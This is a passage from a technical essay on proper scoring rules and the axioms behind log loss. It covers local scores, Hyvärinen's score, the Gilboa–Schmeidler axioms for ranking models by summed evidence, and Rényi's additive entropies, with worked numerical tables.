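4. So far, A might differ between one belief and another. But for any two densities and any two different values of θ, some third density agrees with the first density at one value and with the second at the other. All three must then have the same A. It follows that z u′(z, θ) = A for every positive number z and every θ.
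5. Integrating A/z gives A log z plus a constant of integration. Since the integration is over z, with θ fixed, this constant can be different for each θ, and it is B(θ).

Relative entropy is also positive for continuous forecasts, so the utility is strictly proper whenever A is positive. The exception for yes-or-no questions does not apply, because a continuous outcome has more than two possible values.

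Step 2 assumes that u′ exists and that we can differentiate inside the integral. Step 3 also relies on continuity, since changing a product only at isolated points doesn't change its integral. These assumptions are mostly a convenience if the scientist may report histograms. A histogram over a bounded range cut into equal intervals is a forecast for a finite list of outcomes, and the theorem for that case needs no derivative. Making the intervals ever smaller gives Bernardo's formula again, except perhaps on a set of values with total length zero.

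Waghmare and Ziegel give a shorter proof, using the general formula that recovers a proper score from its entropy. They write the free term as a constant, but their calculation also works if that term varies with the outcome.

### The free term and the choice of units

The free term B cancels when we compare two models on the same data, even if it adds a thousand points whenever the temperature exceeds 30 degrees. The difference between their utilities is A log(q₁/q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the densities the two models assigned to the observed value.

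Changing the units of the outcome adds the same constant to every model's log loss. A degree Celsius covers 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, so converting a density from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides it by 1.8 and raises the log loss by log 1.8, or 0.588. In the table, the observed temperature is 21 degrees Celsius, and both forecasts are normal distributions (bell curves).

| Forecast in Celsius | Log loss, Celsius | Log loss, Fahrenheit |
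|---|---|---|
| Mean 20, standard deviation 2 | 1.737 | 2.325 |
| Mean 22, standard deviation 4 | 2.336 | 2.924 |
| Difference | 0.599 | 0.599 |

If we measured temperature in hundreds of degrees, the first loss would be −2.868. Log loss can therefore be negative for densities, so we can't fix the added constant, which depends on the units, by giving certainty a loss of zero.

A nonlinear change of scale adds a term to the log loss that varies with the outcome. Suppose one team forecasts rainfall x in millimetres and another forecasts log x. The density for log x equals x times the density for x, so switching to log x lowers every model's log loss by log x, which is 0.69 for 2 millimetres of rain and 3.91 for 50. Requiring B to be constant would therefore mean deciding which scale is the right one, because the log loss on one scale has a varying B when expressed on the other.

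The free term matters when someone reads a total loss as an absolute measure of evidence. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) examines methods that weight each parameter value by exp(−loss) instead of by its likelihood. Adding a term that depends only on the data multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Rescaling the weights to sum to one removes that factor, but some users treat the sum before rescaling, which does change, as the evidence for the model. If one team's loss includes an extra 2.303 and a rival team's doesn't, the evidence for the first team's model falls to a tenth of its previous value, although the team's conclusions about its parameters stay the same. The paper concludes that comparing models by such sums requires a further assumption to fix the free term.

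### Scores that use the slope

Ehm and Gneiting interpret locality more broadly than Bernardo, allowing a local score to depend on the density's behaviour in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the outcome, including its derivatives there. A score has order m if it uses the density and its first m derivatives. Bernardo's theorem covers order zero. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) shows that new proper scores appear at every positive even order but at no odd order.

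A simple case shows why the slope alone is not enough. Let s be the slope of the log density at the outcome, and suppose the loss is g(s). Repeating the argument of the proof, with one integration by parts, gives the condition

s g′(s) + s′ g″(s) = constant,

where s′ is the rate at which the slope itself changes. At any point a density can have any combination of s and s′. Changing s′ alone must leave the left side as it was, so g″ is zero and g′ is a fixed number. Then s g′ can be constant only if that number is zero, in which case every forecast gets the same loss.

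For higher orders, Parry and colleagues derive a similar condition and show that each solution is the sum of a multiple of the log loss and a key local score, which stays the same if we multiply the density by a constant. The difference between the two parts comes from the constant A. Multiplying a report by 1 + ε raises its expected log utility by about Aε, so a scientist would gain by inflating the report if densities did not have to integrate to one. For key local scores, A is zero, so inflating the report gains nothing.

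Ehm and Gneiting give a complete description of the scores of order 2 for a broad class of densities. These must be positive everywhere, have four continuous derivatives and fall off faster than any power of x in the tails. Normal and logistic distributions and their finite mixtures all qualify. One simple way to make a strictly proper loss is to take a smooth, strictly concave function K that doesn't grow too fast, and use

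K(s) − s K′(s) − s′ K″(s).

Every such K gives a loss, so there are infinitely many. The simplest choice, K(s) = −s², gives s² + 2s′.

### Hyvärinen's score

In full, the loss s² + 2s′ is

2(log q)″ + ((log q)′)².

Hyvärinen proposed it in 2005 as a way to fit models. To see that it is proper, suppose the true density is p. Integration by parts turns the expected value of 2(log q)″ into the expected value of −2(log p)′(log q)′, provided that p(log q)′ vanishes at both ends of the range. Completing the square then gives an expected loss of

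∫ p ((log q)′ − (log p)′)² dx − ∫ p ((log p)′)² dx.

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when the slopes of log q and log p agree everywhere. Since both densities integrate to one, q must then equal p.

For a normal density with mean μ and variance v, the log density is a constant minus (x − μ)²/(2v). Its slope is −(x − μ)/v and its second derivative is −1/v, so the loss is

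(x − μ)²/v² − 2/v.

The next table shows the expected losses when the outcome has mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecaster reports the right mean but possibly the wrong variance.

| Reported variance | Expected Hyvärinen loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.572 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.419 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 1.516 |

Both losses are lowest for the honest report. Fitting a normal distribution by minimizing Hyvärinen's loss also gives the same mean and variance as maximum likelihood.

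The log loss and the Hyvärinen loss can still disagree badly. Ehm and Gneiting adapt an example from Huber in which the density has two humps, one on each side of zero, and falls to zero between them. Suppose two forecasters use humps of the same shape, proportional to x⁵e⁻ˣ on the positive side, but one puts 90% of the probability on the positive hump and the other puts 10% there. If the outcome is 5, their log losses differ by log 9, or 2.20. Both have a Hyvärinen loss of −0.4, because the weight on a hump changes the height of the density but not the slope of its logarithm. Ehm and Gneiting exclude such densities by requiring them to be positive everywhere. But a density that comes very close to zero between two distant humps causes nearly the same problem, and I think this is a serious weakness in a score for judging forecasts.

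### Fitting without the normalising constant

A loss that doesn't change when the density is multiplied by a constant can be a great advantage in fitting models. Parry and colleagues consider measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, where an outcome x is recorded with probability k(x). The density of the recorded values is k(x) exp(−(x − θ)²/2) divided by its integral, which depends on θ and usually has no simple formula. Maximum likelihood requires this integral, but minimizing Hyvärinen's loss estimates θ without it, as the average of x − (log k)′(x) over the recorded values.

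For example, suppose a sensor misses low readings more often than high ones, with k(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and records the values 0, 1 and 2. The corrections are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, so the estimate is 0.70, compared with a raw average of 1. For discrete outcomes, Dawid and colleagues replace the derivatives with ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. The capture–recapture estimate of the number of fish in a lake used this discrete version.

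Changing the scale of measurement can change the estimate that minimizes Hyvärinen's loss, but not the one that minimizes the log loss. Take waiting times of 1, 2 and 6 minutes and an exponential model with density re⁻ʳˣ. Maximum likelihood estimates the rate r as 1/3 per minute, whether we use the times or their logarithms. On the scale of minutes, Hyvärinen's loss is r² whatever the data, so minimizing it gives a rate of zero. Parry and colleagues attribute this absurd result to the boundary at x = 0, where the exponential density does not fall to zero. The integration by parts therefore leaves a boundary term, and the loss isn't proper. On the logarithmic scale the loss is proper, and the estimate is twice the sum of the times divided by the sum of their squares, which is 18/41, or about 0.44 per minute.

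The new scores do not apply to some models. Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015), in *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"*, give the example of the Laplace distribution, whose density is not differentiable at its peak. They also object that the choice of Hyvärinen's score is arbitrary. It is the simplest of the new scores, but others are also proper and order-2 local.

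### Dependent variables

When the outcome consists of several numbers, Hyvärinen's loss adds a contribution from each coordinate. For two numbers x and y, it is twice the sum of the second derivatives of log q(x, y) in x and in y, plus the sum of the squares of the two first derivatives. If the forecast treats x and y as independent, log q(x, y) is a function of x plus a function of y. Each derivative then involves only one of these functions, so the joint loss is the sum of the separate losses for x and y.

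This fails when the forecast for y depends on x. Suppose a model says that X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that Y, given X = x, is normal with mean x and variance 1. Up to a constant,

log q(x, y) = −x²/2 − (y − x)²/2.

The slope is y − 2x in the x direction and x − y in the y direction, and the second derivatives are −2 and −1. At x = y = 1, the slopes are −1 and 0, so the joint loss is 2(−2 − 1) + 1 = −5.

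We score x first, then y. The loss for x = 1 is 1 − 2 = −1. Given x = 1, the forecast for y is centred on the outcome, so its loss is 0 − 2 = −2, and the total is −3. We can also score y first. Under the same model, y has mean 0 and variance 2, and given y = 1, x has mean 1/2 and variance 1/2.

| How we score x = 1 and y = 1 | Hyvärinen loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | −5 | 2.338 |
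| x, then y given x | −1 − 2 = −3 | 1.419 + 0.919 = 2.338 |
| y, then x given y | −0.75 − 3 = −3.75 | 1.516 + 0.822 = 2.338 |

The joint loss differs from the step-by-step totals because it also depends on how the forecast for y changes with x. When we score y given x, we hold x fixed and differentiate log q(y|x) only in y. The joint loss also differentiates it in x, and here the second derivative in x contributes the missing −2.

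The discrepancy can reverse the ranking of two models. Consider a second model with the same distribution for X, but with Y normal with mean 1 and variance 2/3 regardless of x. Its loss for y = 1 is −3, so its total is −4 however we score it. The first model's total is −3 if we score x and then y, so the second model wins, but −5 if we score both at once, so the first wins. Under the log loss, the second model wins either way.

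*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) finds that the difference persists with unlimited data. In one model, every observation is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In the other, the mean is unknown and has a flat prior over the whole number line. This prior has an infinite integral, so its scale is arbitrary, and so is the second model's log-likelihood. Hyvärinen's loss avoids this problem because it does not change when the density is multiplied by a constant.

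If the mean is 0, however, the more complicated model has the lower joint Hyvärinen loss whenever n times the square of the sample mean exceeds 2. This has a probability of about 16% for any number of observations n. Dawid and Musio therefore recommend forecasting each observation from the earlier ones and adding up the losses, which eventually selects the simpler model. Grazian and colleagues take the conflict between the two procedures as a further sign that the loss is arbitrary, and suggest that it may deter users.

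Additivity over independent questions therefore does not imply the log loss once a loss may use derivatives. It was enough for a loss that depends only on the probability of what happened, but Hyvärinen's loss also depends on slopes, which the height of a joint density does not determine. Adding h times Hyvärinen's loss to the log loss, for any h > 0, gives another strictly proper loss of order 2 that adds over independent questions. In the example, its three totals would be 2.338 − 5h, 2.338 − 3h and 2.338 − 3.75h. Additivity along the chain rule requires these totals to be equal, which they are only if h is zero.

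## Ranking models by the data

The derivations so far start from numbers attached to forecasts. In *Inductive Inference*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2003) start only from rankings of models, which may come from expert judgement, a formula or the profit from betting on each model's forecasts. They give conditions under which such rankings can be reproduced by adding up one number per observation for each model. These numbers need not be log-likelihoods.

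### Four conditions on rankings

A database I lists the number of times, I(z), that each kind of observation z occurs. For a conditional model, z is an input together with its outcome, such as "cloudy morning, then rain". The database I + J adds the counts of I and J, and kI is k copies of I. The person must be able to rank the models on hypothetical databases as well as the one they have.

We write a ≽ b on I if model a is at least as good as model b given database I, and a ≻ b on I if a is strictly better.

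| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The person can compare any two models on any database, without going round in circles. | For every I, ≽ on I is complete and transitive. |
| Combination | If one model is at least as good on each of two databases, it is at least as good on their union. If it is also strictly better on one of them, it is strictly better on the union. | If a ≽ b on I and on J, then a ≽ b on I + J. If also a ≻ b on I, then a ≻ b on I + J. |
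| Archimedean condition | Enough copies of favourable evidence outweigh any other database. | If a ≻ b on I, then for every J there is a k with a ≻ b on kI + J. |
| Diversity | For any four models and any order of them, some database ranks them in that order. | For all distinct a, b, c and d, there is an I with a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d on I. |

Combination excludes some sensible-looking rules, such as comparing models by their median loss. The table shows the losses of two models on two batches of three observations.

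| | Losses of A | Losses of B | Medians | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 1, 1, 9 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 and 2 | 11 and 6 |
| Second batch | 11, 11, 19 | 12, 12, 12 | 11 and 12 | 41 and 36 |
| Both batches | all six | all six | 10 and 7 | 52 and 42 |

Ranked by median loss, A is better than B in each batch but worse in the union, where A's median is 10 and B's is 7. A's loss of 9 in the first batch does not affect its median there, but it is one of A's middle two losses in the union. Ranked by total loss, B is better in both batches and in the union.

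Comparing models by their largest loss violates only the strict part of the combination axiom. Suppose model a has a loss of 1 and model b a loss of 2 on one observation, and both have a loss of 5 on another. Then a is strictly better on the first observation and ties with b on the second, but the two models tie on the combined data because both have a largest loss of 5.

The Archimedean condition excludes rules that give gross errors absolute priority, as continuity did in the argument about grouping. It also excludes the log loss when a model gives zero probability to a possible observation, because no amount of good forecasting can make up for an infinite loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore have in mind models that give every possible observation a positive probability.

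Diversity is a richness condition, and a ranking can be based on a sum without satisfying it. For example, three models of a coin might give heads a probability of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Ranking them by likelihood meets the other conditions but fails diversity, because no record of tosses puts the 0.5 model last.

### From rankings to sums

*Second-order Inductive Inference* (O'Callaghan, 2019) gives a version of the proof, which involves treating databases as points in space and finding the boundary between those where one model ranks higher and those where the other does.

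1. By combination, k copies of a database rank two models in the same way as one copy. Only the proportions matter, so we can also allow fractional counts, which become whole numbers when we multiply by a common denominator.
2. Give each database one coordinate for each kind of observation. If a beats b at two points, then by combination a also beats b at every point with fractional coordinates on the line between them. The region where a wins is therefore convex, and so is the region where b wins. The two regions do not overlap.
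3. A hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates any two such regions. It passes through the origin, because only proportions matter. This means that there are numbers d(z) for which the sum of I(z) d(z) is never negative where a wins and never positive where b wins. A win for a cannot lie on the hyperplane itself. By the Archimedean condition, it would remain a win after we mixed in a little of a database from b's side, but the mixture would lie on b's side. Ties cannot lie off the hyperplane, because enough copies of a tie on a's side would pull one of b's wins across, although by combination it would remain a win for b. So a ≽ b on I exactly when the sum is zero or more.
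4. Each pair of models has its own numbers, determined up to a positive factor. By transitivity, a database that ties a with b and b with c also ties a with c. The hyperplane for a and c therefore contains the intersection of the other two, and we can choose the factors so that d for a and c is d for a and b plus d for b and c.
5. Diversity ensures that the factors chosen for different triples agree. Now pick any model as a reference and let v(a, z) be the value of d(z) for a against the reference. Then

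a ≽ b on I exactly when Σ I(z) v(a, z) ≥ Σ I(z) v(b, z).

An example with four models shows why step 5 needs diversity. Suppose the only observations are rainy and dry days, and r is the number of rainy days per dry day. Someone ranks a above b when r exceeds 1, b above c when it exceeds 2, and c above d when it exceeds 3. They also rank a above c when r exceeds 1.5, and b above d when it exceeds 2.5. If these rankings came from sums, the numbers for the neighbouring pairs would have to be proportional to (1, −1), (1, −2) and (1, −3), with the same factor for all three. Adding them gives (3, −6), so the person would have to rank a above d when r exceeds exactly 2. But they could rank a above d when r exceeds 2.1. Their rankings would still be transitive and meet both combination and the Archimedean condition, but no sums would reproduce them. Diversity fails here because only seven of the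 24 possible orders of the four models occur.

O'Callaghan replaces diversity with two requirements. Every set of three models must appear in at least three of its six possible orders, and it must be possible to keep the rankings transitive when a new kind of observation arrives. The example meets the first requirement but not the second.

The numbers v(a, z) are unique up to a common positive factor and an added term that may vary with the observation but not with the model. Bernardo's theorem leaves the same freedom. Here addition follows from conditions on rankings, whereas it was a separate choice in the argument about grouping. The rankings still don't determine the scale on which to report the sum.

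### Other sums satisfy combination too

Ranking models by total quadratic loss, or by the total of any other loss, also satisfies combination, because adding two inequalities between totals preserves their direction. Suppose model A gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day, model B gives it 0.6, and the record contains 12 rainy days and 5 dry ones.

| | Rainy day | Dry day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
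| Log loss, A | 0.223 | 1.609 | 10.725 |
| Log loss, B | 0.511 | 0.916 | 10.711 |
| Quadratic loss, A | 0.08 | 1.28 | 7.36 |
| Quadratic loss, B | 0.32 | 0.72 | 7.44 |

B wins by log loss and A by quadratic loss. The four conditions give no reason to prefer one verdict to the other.

The likelihood is only an interpretation of the numbers v(a, z). *Cognitive Foundations of Probability* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2002) points out that we can shift these numbers until they are all negative and then read them as logarithms of the probability of z according to a. These probabilities describe the person's rankings and may differ from the probabilities in the models. For example, ranking A and B by quadratic loss is the same as ranking two other models by likelihood, which give rain probabilities of about 0.779 and 0.613.

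The 2010 paper derives what it calls the log-likelihood in the same way. None of its five conditions involves the models' own probabilities, and Gilboa and Schmeidler do not supply the further assumption needed to match v(a, z) to those probabilities. They compare this to Leonard Savage's theory, which derives a gambler's subjective probabilities from the gambler's choices. If the gambler is betting on a roulette wheel, concluding that these probabilities match the wheel's requires a further assumption.

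Assuming that two models tie whenever they assign the whole database the same probability would close the gap. For a single observation, this means that v(a, z) depends only on z and the probability a assigned to it, and for a pair of observations, that only the product of the two probabilities matters. If a higher probability never counts against a model, Cauchy's equation then gives v(a, z) = c log p + b(z), where p is the probability a assigned to z. However, accepting this assumption already means accepting most of the case for the likelihood.

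Requiring the score for each observation to be local and proper would also lead to a logarithmic score if there are at least three possible outcomes. The combination axiom would still allow a different scale for each input, because a weighted sum of log losses is still a sum.

### A fixed number for each model

Combination is too strict for someone who prefers simple models. Suppose the simple model is a fair coin, and a more complex model gives heads a probability of 0.7. In each of two batches of ten tosses, eight land heads. The complex model has the higher log-likelihood in each batch, by 1.67. If it carries a penalty of 2 for its complexity, the fair coin ranks higher in both batches. In the union, the complex model's advantage doubles to 3.34 but the penalty is still 2, so it ranks higher than the fair coin.

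To allow for this, Gilboa and Schmeidler replace combination with a weaker axiom, recombination, which compares two ways of splitting the same observations. If I + J = K + L, then a cannot be at least as good as b on both I and J while b is at least as good as a on both K and L and strictly better on one of them. Adding a fixed number for each model cannot violate this, because the number appears twice in each split.

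With matching changes to the Archimedean condition and diversity, and one more richness condition, the theorem becomes

a ≽ b on I exactly when w(a) + Σ I(z) v(a, z) ≥ w(b) + Σ I(z) v(b, z),

where w(a) is a fixed number for model a. The proof first removes the fixed numbers. It counts the evidence in I as favouring a over b if adding I to some database changes the ranking from b ahead to a ahead. Recombination ensures that the same I never favours b over a as well. These comparisons of evidence satisfy the conditions of the 2003 theorem, which supplies v. A database on which a and b tie then reveals the difference between w(a) and w(b), since this difference must exactly offset the evidence.

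The extra richness condition, solvability, requires that we can extend any database until any three given models tie. Without it, a preference for simplicity can be too weak for any number to represent. Suppose a rainy day favours a by 1 and a dry day favours b by √2. Since √2 is irrational, the evidence is never exactly balanced once there are any data. To represent someone who chooses a before seeing data and otherwise follows the evidence, w(a) must be larger than w(b). But however small we make the difference, some database favours b by less than that, so a would be wrongly ranked above b.

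Gilboa and Schmeidler present the result as generalizing two well-known criteria. Akaike's information criterion subtracts the number of fitted parameters from the log-likelihood. (The 2010 paper subtracts twice that number, the usual penalty when one also doubles the log-likelihood.) Minimum description length subtracts the length of the shortest description of the theory. For each batch of ten tosses with eight heads, the log-likelihood of the coin with probability 0.7 increases by 2.41 bits relative to that of the fair coin. If its description is 10 bits longer, it first ranks above the fair coin after five such batches.

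The link with Akaike's criterion is weaker than it looks, because in practice people refit the parameters to each database. Suppose we compare a fair coin with a coin whose probability of heads we fit to the data, and give the fitted coin a penalty of 1. On ten heads, the fitted coin scores −1 and the fair coin −6.93, and the scores are the same on ten tails. But if we split the same twenty tosses into two databases of five heads and five tails each, the fair coin scores higher on both, by −6.93 to −7.93. This violates recombination. Gilboa and Schmeidler's diversity condition excludes such comparisons, since it does not allow one theory to generalize another. The theorem therefore supports a fixed penalty for fully specified models, which suits description length better than Akaike's criterion.

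Recombination also counts against the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty for each parameter is half the logarithm of the number of observations. Suppose each of 100 observations favours a model with one extra parameter by 0.03. If the observations are split into two databases of 50, the evidence in each is 1.5, less than the penalty of 1.96, so the simpler model ranks higher in both. If they are split into databases of 1 and 99, the evidence exceeds the penalty in each (0.03 against 0, and 2.97 against 2.30), so the more complex model ranks higher in both.

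The axioms do not determine how to measure complexity. Gilboa and Schmeidler doubt that description length captures the intuitive idea of complexity, because it makes y = 1.30972x much more complex than y = 2x. A Bayesian can read w(a) as the logarithm of the prior probability of a, which makes the whole sum the logarithm of the posterior probability of a, up to a constant. But the rankings alone do not determine the priors, because doubling every v and w leaves the rankings unchanged while turning prior odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. The rankings determine the prior odds only if v must equal the logarithm of the model's own probabilities.

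### Observations that matter together

Combination and recombination both assume that each observation contributes the same evidence whatever else is in the database. Gilboa and Schmeidler illustrate the problem with a common disease that causes either of two symptoms but very rarely both. If a doctor observes the first symptom twice in a patient, the common disease is more likely, and the same is true of the second symptom. If the doctor observes each symptom once, a rarer disease is more likely. Pooling the two single-symptom databases gives the same four observations as pooling two mixed ones, but the first pair supports the common disease and the second pair the rarer one, so the doctor's sensible judgements violate recombination. The reply is that the axiom deliberately excludes this kind of learning, and that it holds if the observations are statistically independent. The doctor can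 also restore it by treating each patient, rather than each symptom, as one observation.

Even ranking by likelihood can violate combination if a model learns as it goes. Suppose one model initially treats every bias of a coin as equally likely, and another assumes the coin is fair. The learning model gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11, while the fair-coin model gives it 1/1,024, and the same is true for ten tails. But the learning model gives any particular sequence of ten heads and ten tails a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, while the fair-coin model gives it about 1 in 1.05 million. The learning model therefore ranks higher on each half of the data but lower on the union, like the model with the lower medians. Both models assign probabilities that don't depend on the order of the tosses, so exchangeability is not enough to guarantee combination.

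Including the earlier tosses in the input restores the sum. If the ten heads come first, the learning model does better on those tosses but much worse on the ten tails, which it now forecasts after seeing only heads. The second half is therefore a different database from ten tails at the start. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, argue similarly that when the order of the data matters, ignoring it is a mild assumption if each case records when it happened. But observations with different histories or dates then count as different kinds, so the axioms must rely more on hypothetical repetitions.

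Simpson's paradox looks like another counterexample. Suppose one department admits 18 of 20 women and 64 of 80 men, and another admits 24 of 80 women and 4 of 20 men. Women have the higher admission rate in each department (90% to 80% and 30% to 20%) but the lower rate overall (42% to 68%). If the records are split by department, each set suggests that the university favours women, but if they are split at random, each set suggests that it favours men. Gilboa and Schmeidler reply that their model does not apply here, because a single application has no bearing on either theory. They suggest using pairs in which a man and a similar woman applied to the same department and it admitted only one of them. The paradox then disappears because each pair is direct evidence.

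They give the same reply about theories of patterns, such as the theory that a sequence is random, which a single observation can't support or undermine. This restricts the theorem considerably, but it often applies to conditional models. For example, the theory that coin tosses tend to alternate becomes a conditional model if it gives each toss a 90% chance of differing from the one before. Every toss after the first is then evidence for or against it.

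A harder case is when data change our view of which other data are relevant. O'Callaghan repeats an example from the 2003 paper. Mary chose restaurant x over restaurant y, which suggests that John would too. A second database contains no choices between x and y, so on its own it leaves them tied, but it shows that John and Mary consistently disagree about other restaurants. Together the two databases suggest that John would choose y. *Learning What is Similar* gives a political example. After two failed revolutions in the Soviet bloc, a successful one in Poland raises the success rate only to one in three. But it also suggests that attempts since glasnost, the Soviet policy of openness, differ from earlier ones, and the success rate since glasnost is one in one.

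O'Callaghan replies that Mary's choice was incomplete evidence from the start, and that a prudent forecaster would allow for omitted information before drawing a conclusion from it. The forecaster must then anticipate what may turn out to matter, and if they cannot, they may have to give up combination. O'Callaghan notes that, with some extra regularity conditions, a numerical score for each model on each database can still represent the forecaster's rankings, but the score need not be a sum over observations, as with the learning coin's likelihood.

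## Information measures: what additivity leaves open

Additivity over independent questions was enough to single out the log loss among monotone local losses. It is not enough for entropy and relative entropy, which are averages of log losses. The entropy of a distribution p is an honest forecaster's average log loss,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

and the entropies of independent questions add. But so do other measures of uncertainty. Hartley's entropy, for example, is the logarithm of the number of outcomes with positive probability. Two independent questions with three and four possible answers have twelve possible answers together, and log 12 = log 3 + log 4. Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, published in 1961, noted that additivity over independent questions is much weaker than the full chain rule, and gave an infinite family of measures that satisfy it.

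### Other ways to average the log loss

Rényi kept the log loss for single outcomes but averaged it differently. To derive the log loss, Rényi allowed incomplete distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than one because the result of the experiment is not always observable. A single probability then counts as a distribution, and additivity and continuity make its entropy a logarithm, by the same equation as for a local loss. Rényi also required the entropy of two incomplete distributions put together to be the mean of their entropies, weighted by their total probabilities. With the arithmetic mean, this gives Shannon's entropy, the H(p) above.

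A generalized mean first converts each value with a continuous, strictly monotonic function g, then takes the plain mean and converts it back:

g⁻¹(w₁g(x₁) + … + wₙg(xₙ)), where the weights w add up to one.

With g(x) = exp(tx), this is the exponential mean,

M(t) = (1/t) log(w₁ exp(tx₁) + … + wₙ exp(txₙ)).

M(t) approaches the plain mean as t approaches zero. Large losses have more influence when t is positive and less when t is negative. When x is a log loss, exp(−x) is the probability, so M(−1) is minus the logarithm of the mean probability.

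The table applies these means to the running example (probabilities of 0.5 each for Model A, and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for Model B).

| Average of the three log losses | Model A | Model B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss (t → −∞) | 0.693 | 0.223 | B |
| Minus the log of the mean probability (t = −1) | 0.693 | 0.629 | B |
| Plain mean (t = 0) | 0.693 | 0.781 | A |
| Log of the mean of 1/p (t = 1) | 0.693 | 0.970 | A |
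| Largest loss (t → ∞) | 0.693 | 1.609 | A |

A's losses are all equal, so every mean gives 0.693. B's losses vary widely, and B ranks above A if t is below about −0.53. With t = −1, the ranking is the same as if we had added the probabilities. Starting from a logarithmic loss for each outcome therefore does not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

### Why only two kinds of mean are additive

A mean is additive if, for any two independent random losses, the mean of their sum equals the sum of their means. Most generalized means are not additive. For example, if a loss is 1 or 3 with equal probability, its root mean square is 2.236. Adding a constant loss of 1 makes the total 2 or 4. Additivity would require a root mean square of 3.236, but it is 3.162.

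Rényi proved that only linear and exponential functions g give additive means. He gives the proof for a measure that compares two distributions, and it needs only the case where one loss is a constant y.

1. Adding y to every loss must add y to the mean. It follows that the functions g(x) and g(x + y) produce the same mean.
2. Two functions produce the same generalized mean only if one is a multiple of the other plus a constant. So g(x + y) = a(y) g(x) + b(y), where a and b depend only on y.
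3. Subtracting a constant from g does not change the mean, so we can assume that g(0) = 0. Putting x = 0 then gives b(y) = g(y).
4. Exchanging x and y leaves g(x + y) unchanged, so a(y) g(x) + g(y) = a(x) g(y) + g(x). After rearrangement, (a(x) − 1)/g(x) equals (a(y) − 1)/g(y). This ratio must therefore be a constant, k.
5. If k is zero, a is always 1, and g satisfies Cauchy's equation. Since g is monotonic, g(x) = cx, which gives the plain mean. If k is not zero, substitution gives a(x + y) = a(x) a(y). Then a is an exponential function, and g = (a − 1)/k gives an exponential mean.

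Both kinds of mean are additive. The exponential mean is additive because, when X and Y are independent, the expected value of exp(t(X + Y)) is the product of the expected values of exp(tX) and exp(tY). *Uniqueness of Nonextensive entropy under Renyi's Recipe* states the same result for generalized means of any random variable.

Taking the exponential mean of an honest forecaster's log losses gives Rényi's entropy of order a, where a = 1 − t:

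log(Σ p(y)ᵃ)/(1 − a).

The entropy of order 1, defined as a limit, is Shannon's, and the entropy of order 0 is Hartley's. Aczél reports that we can exclude zero and negative orders by requiring the entropy of a yes-or-no question to approach zero as one answer becomes certain, but this requirement still allows every positive order.

### Dropping the formula for the mean

Rényi's theorem assumes a generalized mean. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and considers any rule that summarizes a bounded random quantity by one number and gives a constant its own value. The rule must be additive over independent quantities and monotone. Monotone means that if, for every level, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it, then X's number is at least as high as Y's. The variance is additive but fails this condition, while the median satisfies it but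 is not additive.

Mu and colleagues prove that the rules with both properties are exactly the weighted averages of exponential means, including the plain mean, the minimum and the maximum. One such rule, half the plain mean plus half the maximum, gives Model B a value of 1.195. If the theorem covers normally distributed losses, every such rule gives those losses a value equal to their mean plus a fixed multiple of their variance. Additivity therefore does not determine how much the spread of the losses should count.

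If we also required additivity for dependent losses, only the plain mean would qualify. Suppose one loss is 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if it lands tails and 0 otherwise. Their total is always 1, so both the plain mean and the exponential mean of the total are 1. The plain means of the two losses are 0.5 each and add up to 1, but their exponential means with t = 1 are 0.620 each and add up to 1.240.

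*Monotone Additive Statistics on Heavy-Tailed Convolution Semigroups* (Fritz, Mu and Tamuz, 2019) shows that allowing quantities with heavier tails also leaves multiples of the plain mean as the only monotone additive rules. Suppose X has a higher mean than Y, and we add the same independent noise to both. If the noise has a sufficiently wide Laplace distribution (two exponential tails back to back), X plus noise is at least as likely as Y plus noise to exceed any given level. A monotone rule must then rank X plus noise at least as high as Y plus noise. Additivity lets us cancel the noise, so the rule cannot rank Y above X.

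This argument is of limited use for log losses because it uses noise with no lower limit, whereas the log loss of a probability is never negative. For nonnegative losses, M(−1), the average that favours Model B, is always finite, monotone and additive. The theorem excludes it only if losses can be arbitrarily far below zero, as they can for probability densities.

### The chain rule for entropy

The chain rule for entropy requires more than additivity over independent questions. The entropy of two questions together must equal the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second given the answer to the first:

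H(first and second) = H(first) + Σ p(a) H(second given a).

For the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), we can ask whether the first outcome occurred and, if it did not, which of the other two did. We need to ask the second question with probability 0.4, and its two answers then have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

| Entropy | All at once | In two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley (order 0) | 1.099 | 0.693 + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.970 |
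| Order 1/2 | 0.988 | 0.683 + 0.4 × 0.624 = 0.933 |
| Shannon (order 1) | 0.898 | 0.673 + 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.898 |
| Order 2 | 0.777 | 0.654 + 0.4 × 0.470 = 0.842 |

Rényi presents a theorem of Faddeev's that Shannon's entropy is the only measure that satisfies the chain rule, provided that the measure does not depend on the order of the outcomes and is continuous for yes-or-no questions. The choice of unit then fixes the scale.

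The proof starts with f(n), the entropy of n equally likely outcomes. Choosing one of n groups and then one of its m members gives f(nm) = f(n) + f(m). Like the prime-factor loss, the number of prime factors, counted with repetition, also satisfies this equation, but it jumps from 1 at 127 to 7 at 128. Continuity and the chain rule exclude such jumps by making f(n + 1) − f(n) approach zero. A lemma first proved by Erdős then gives f(n) = c log n.

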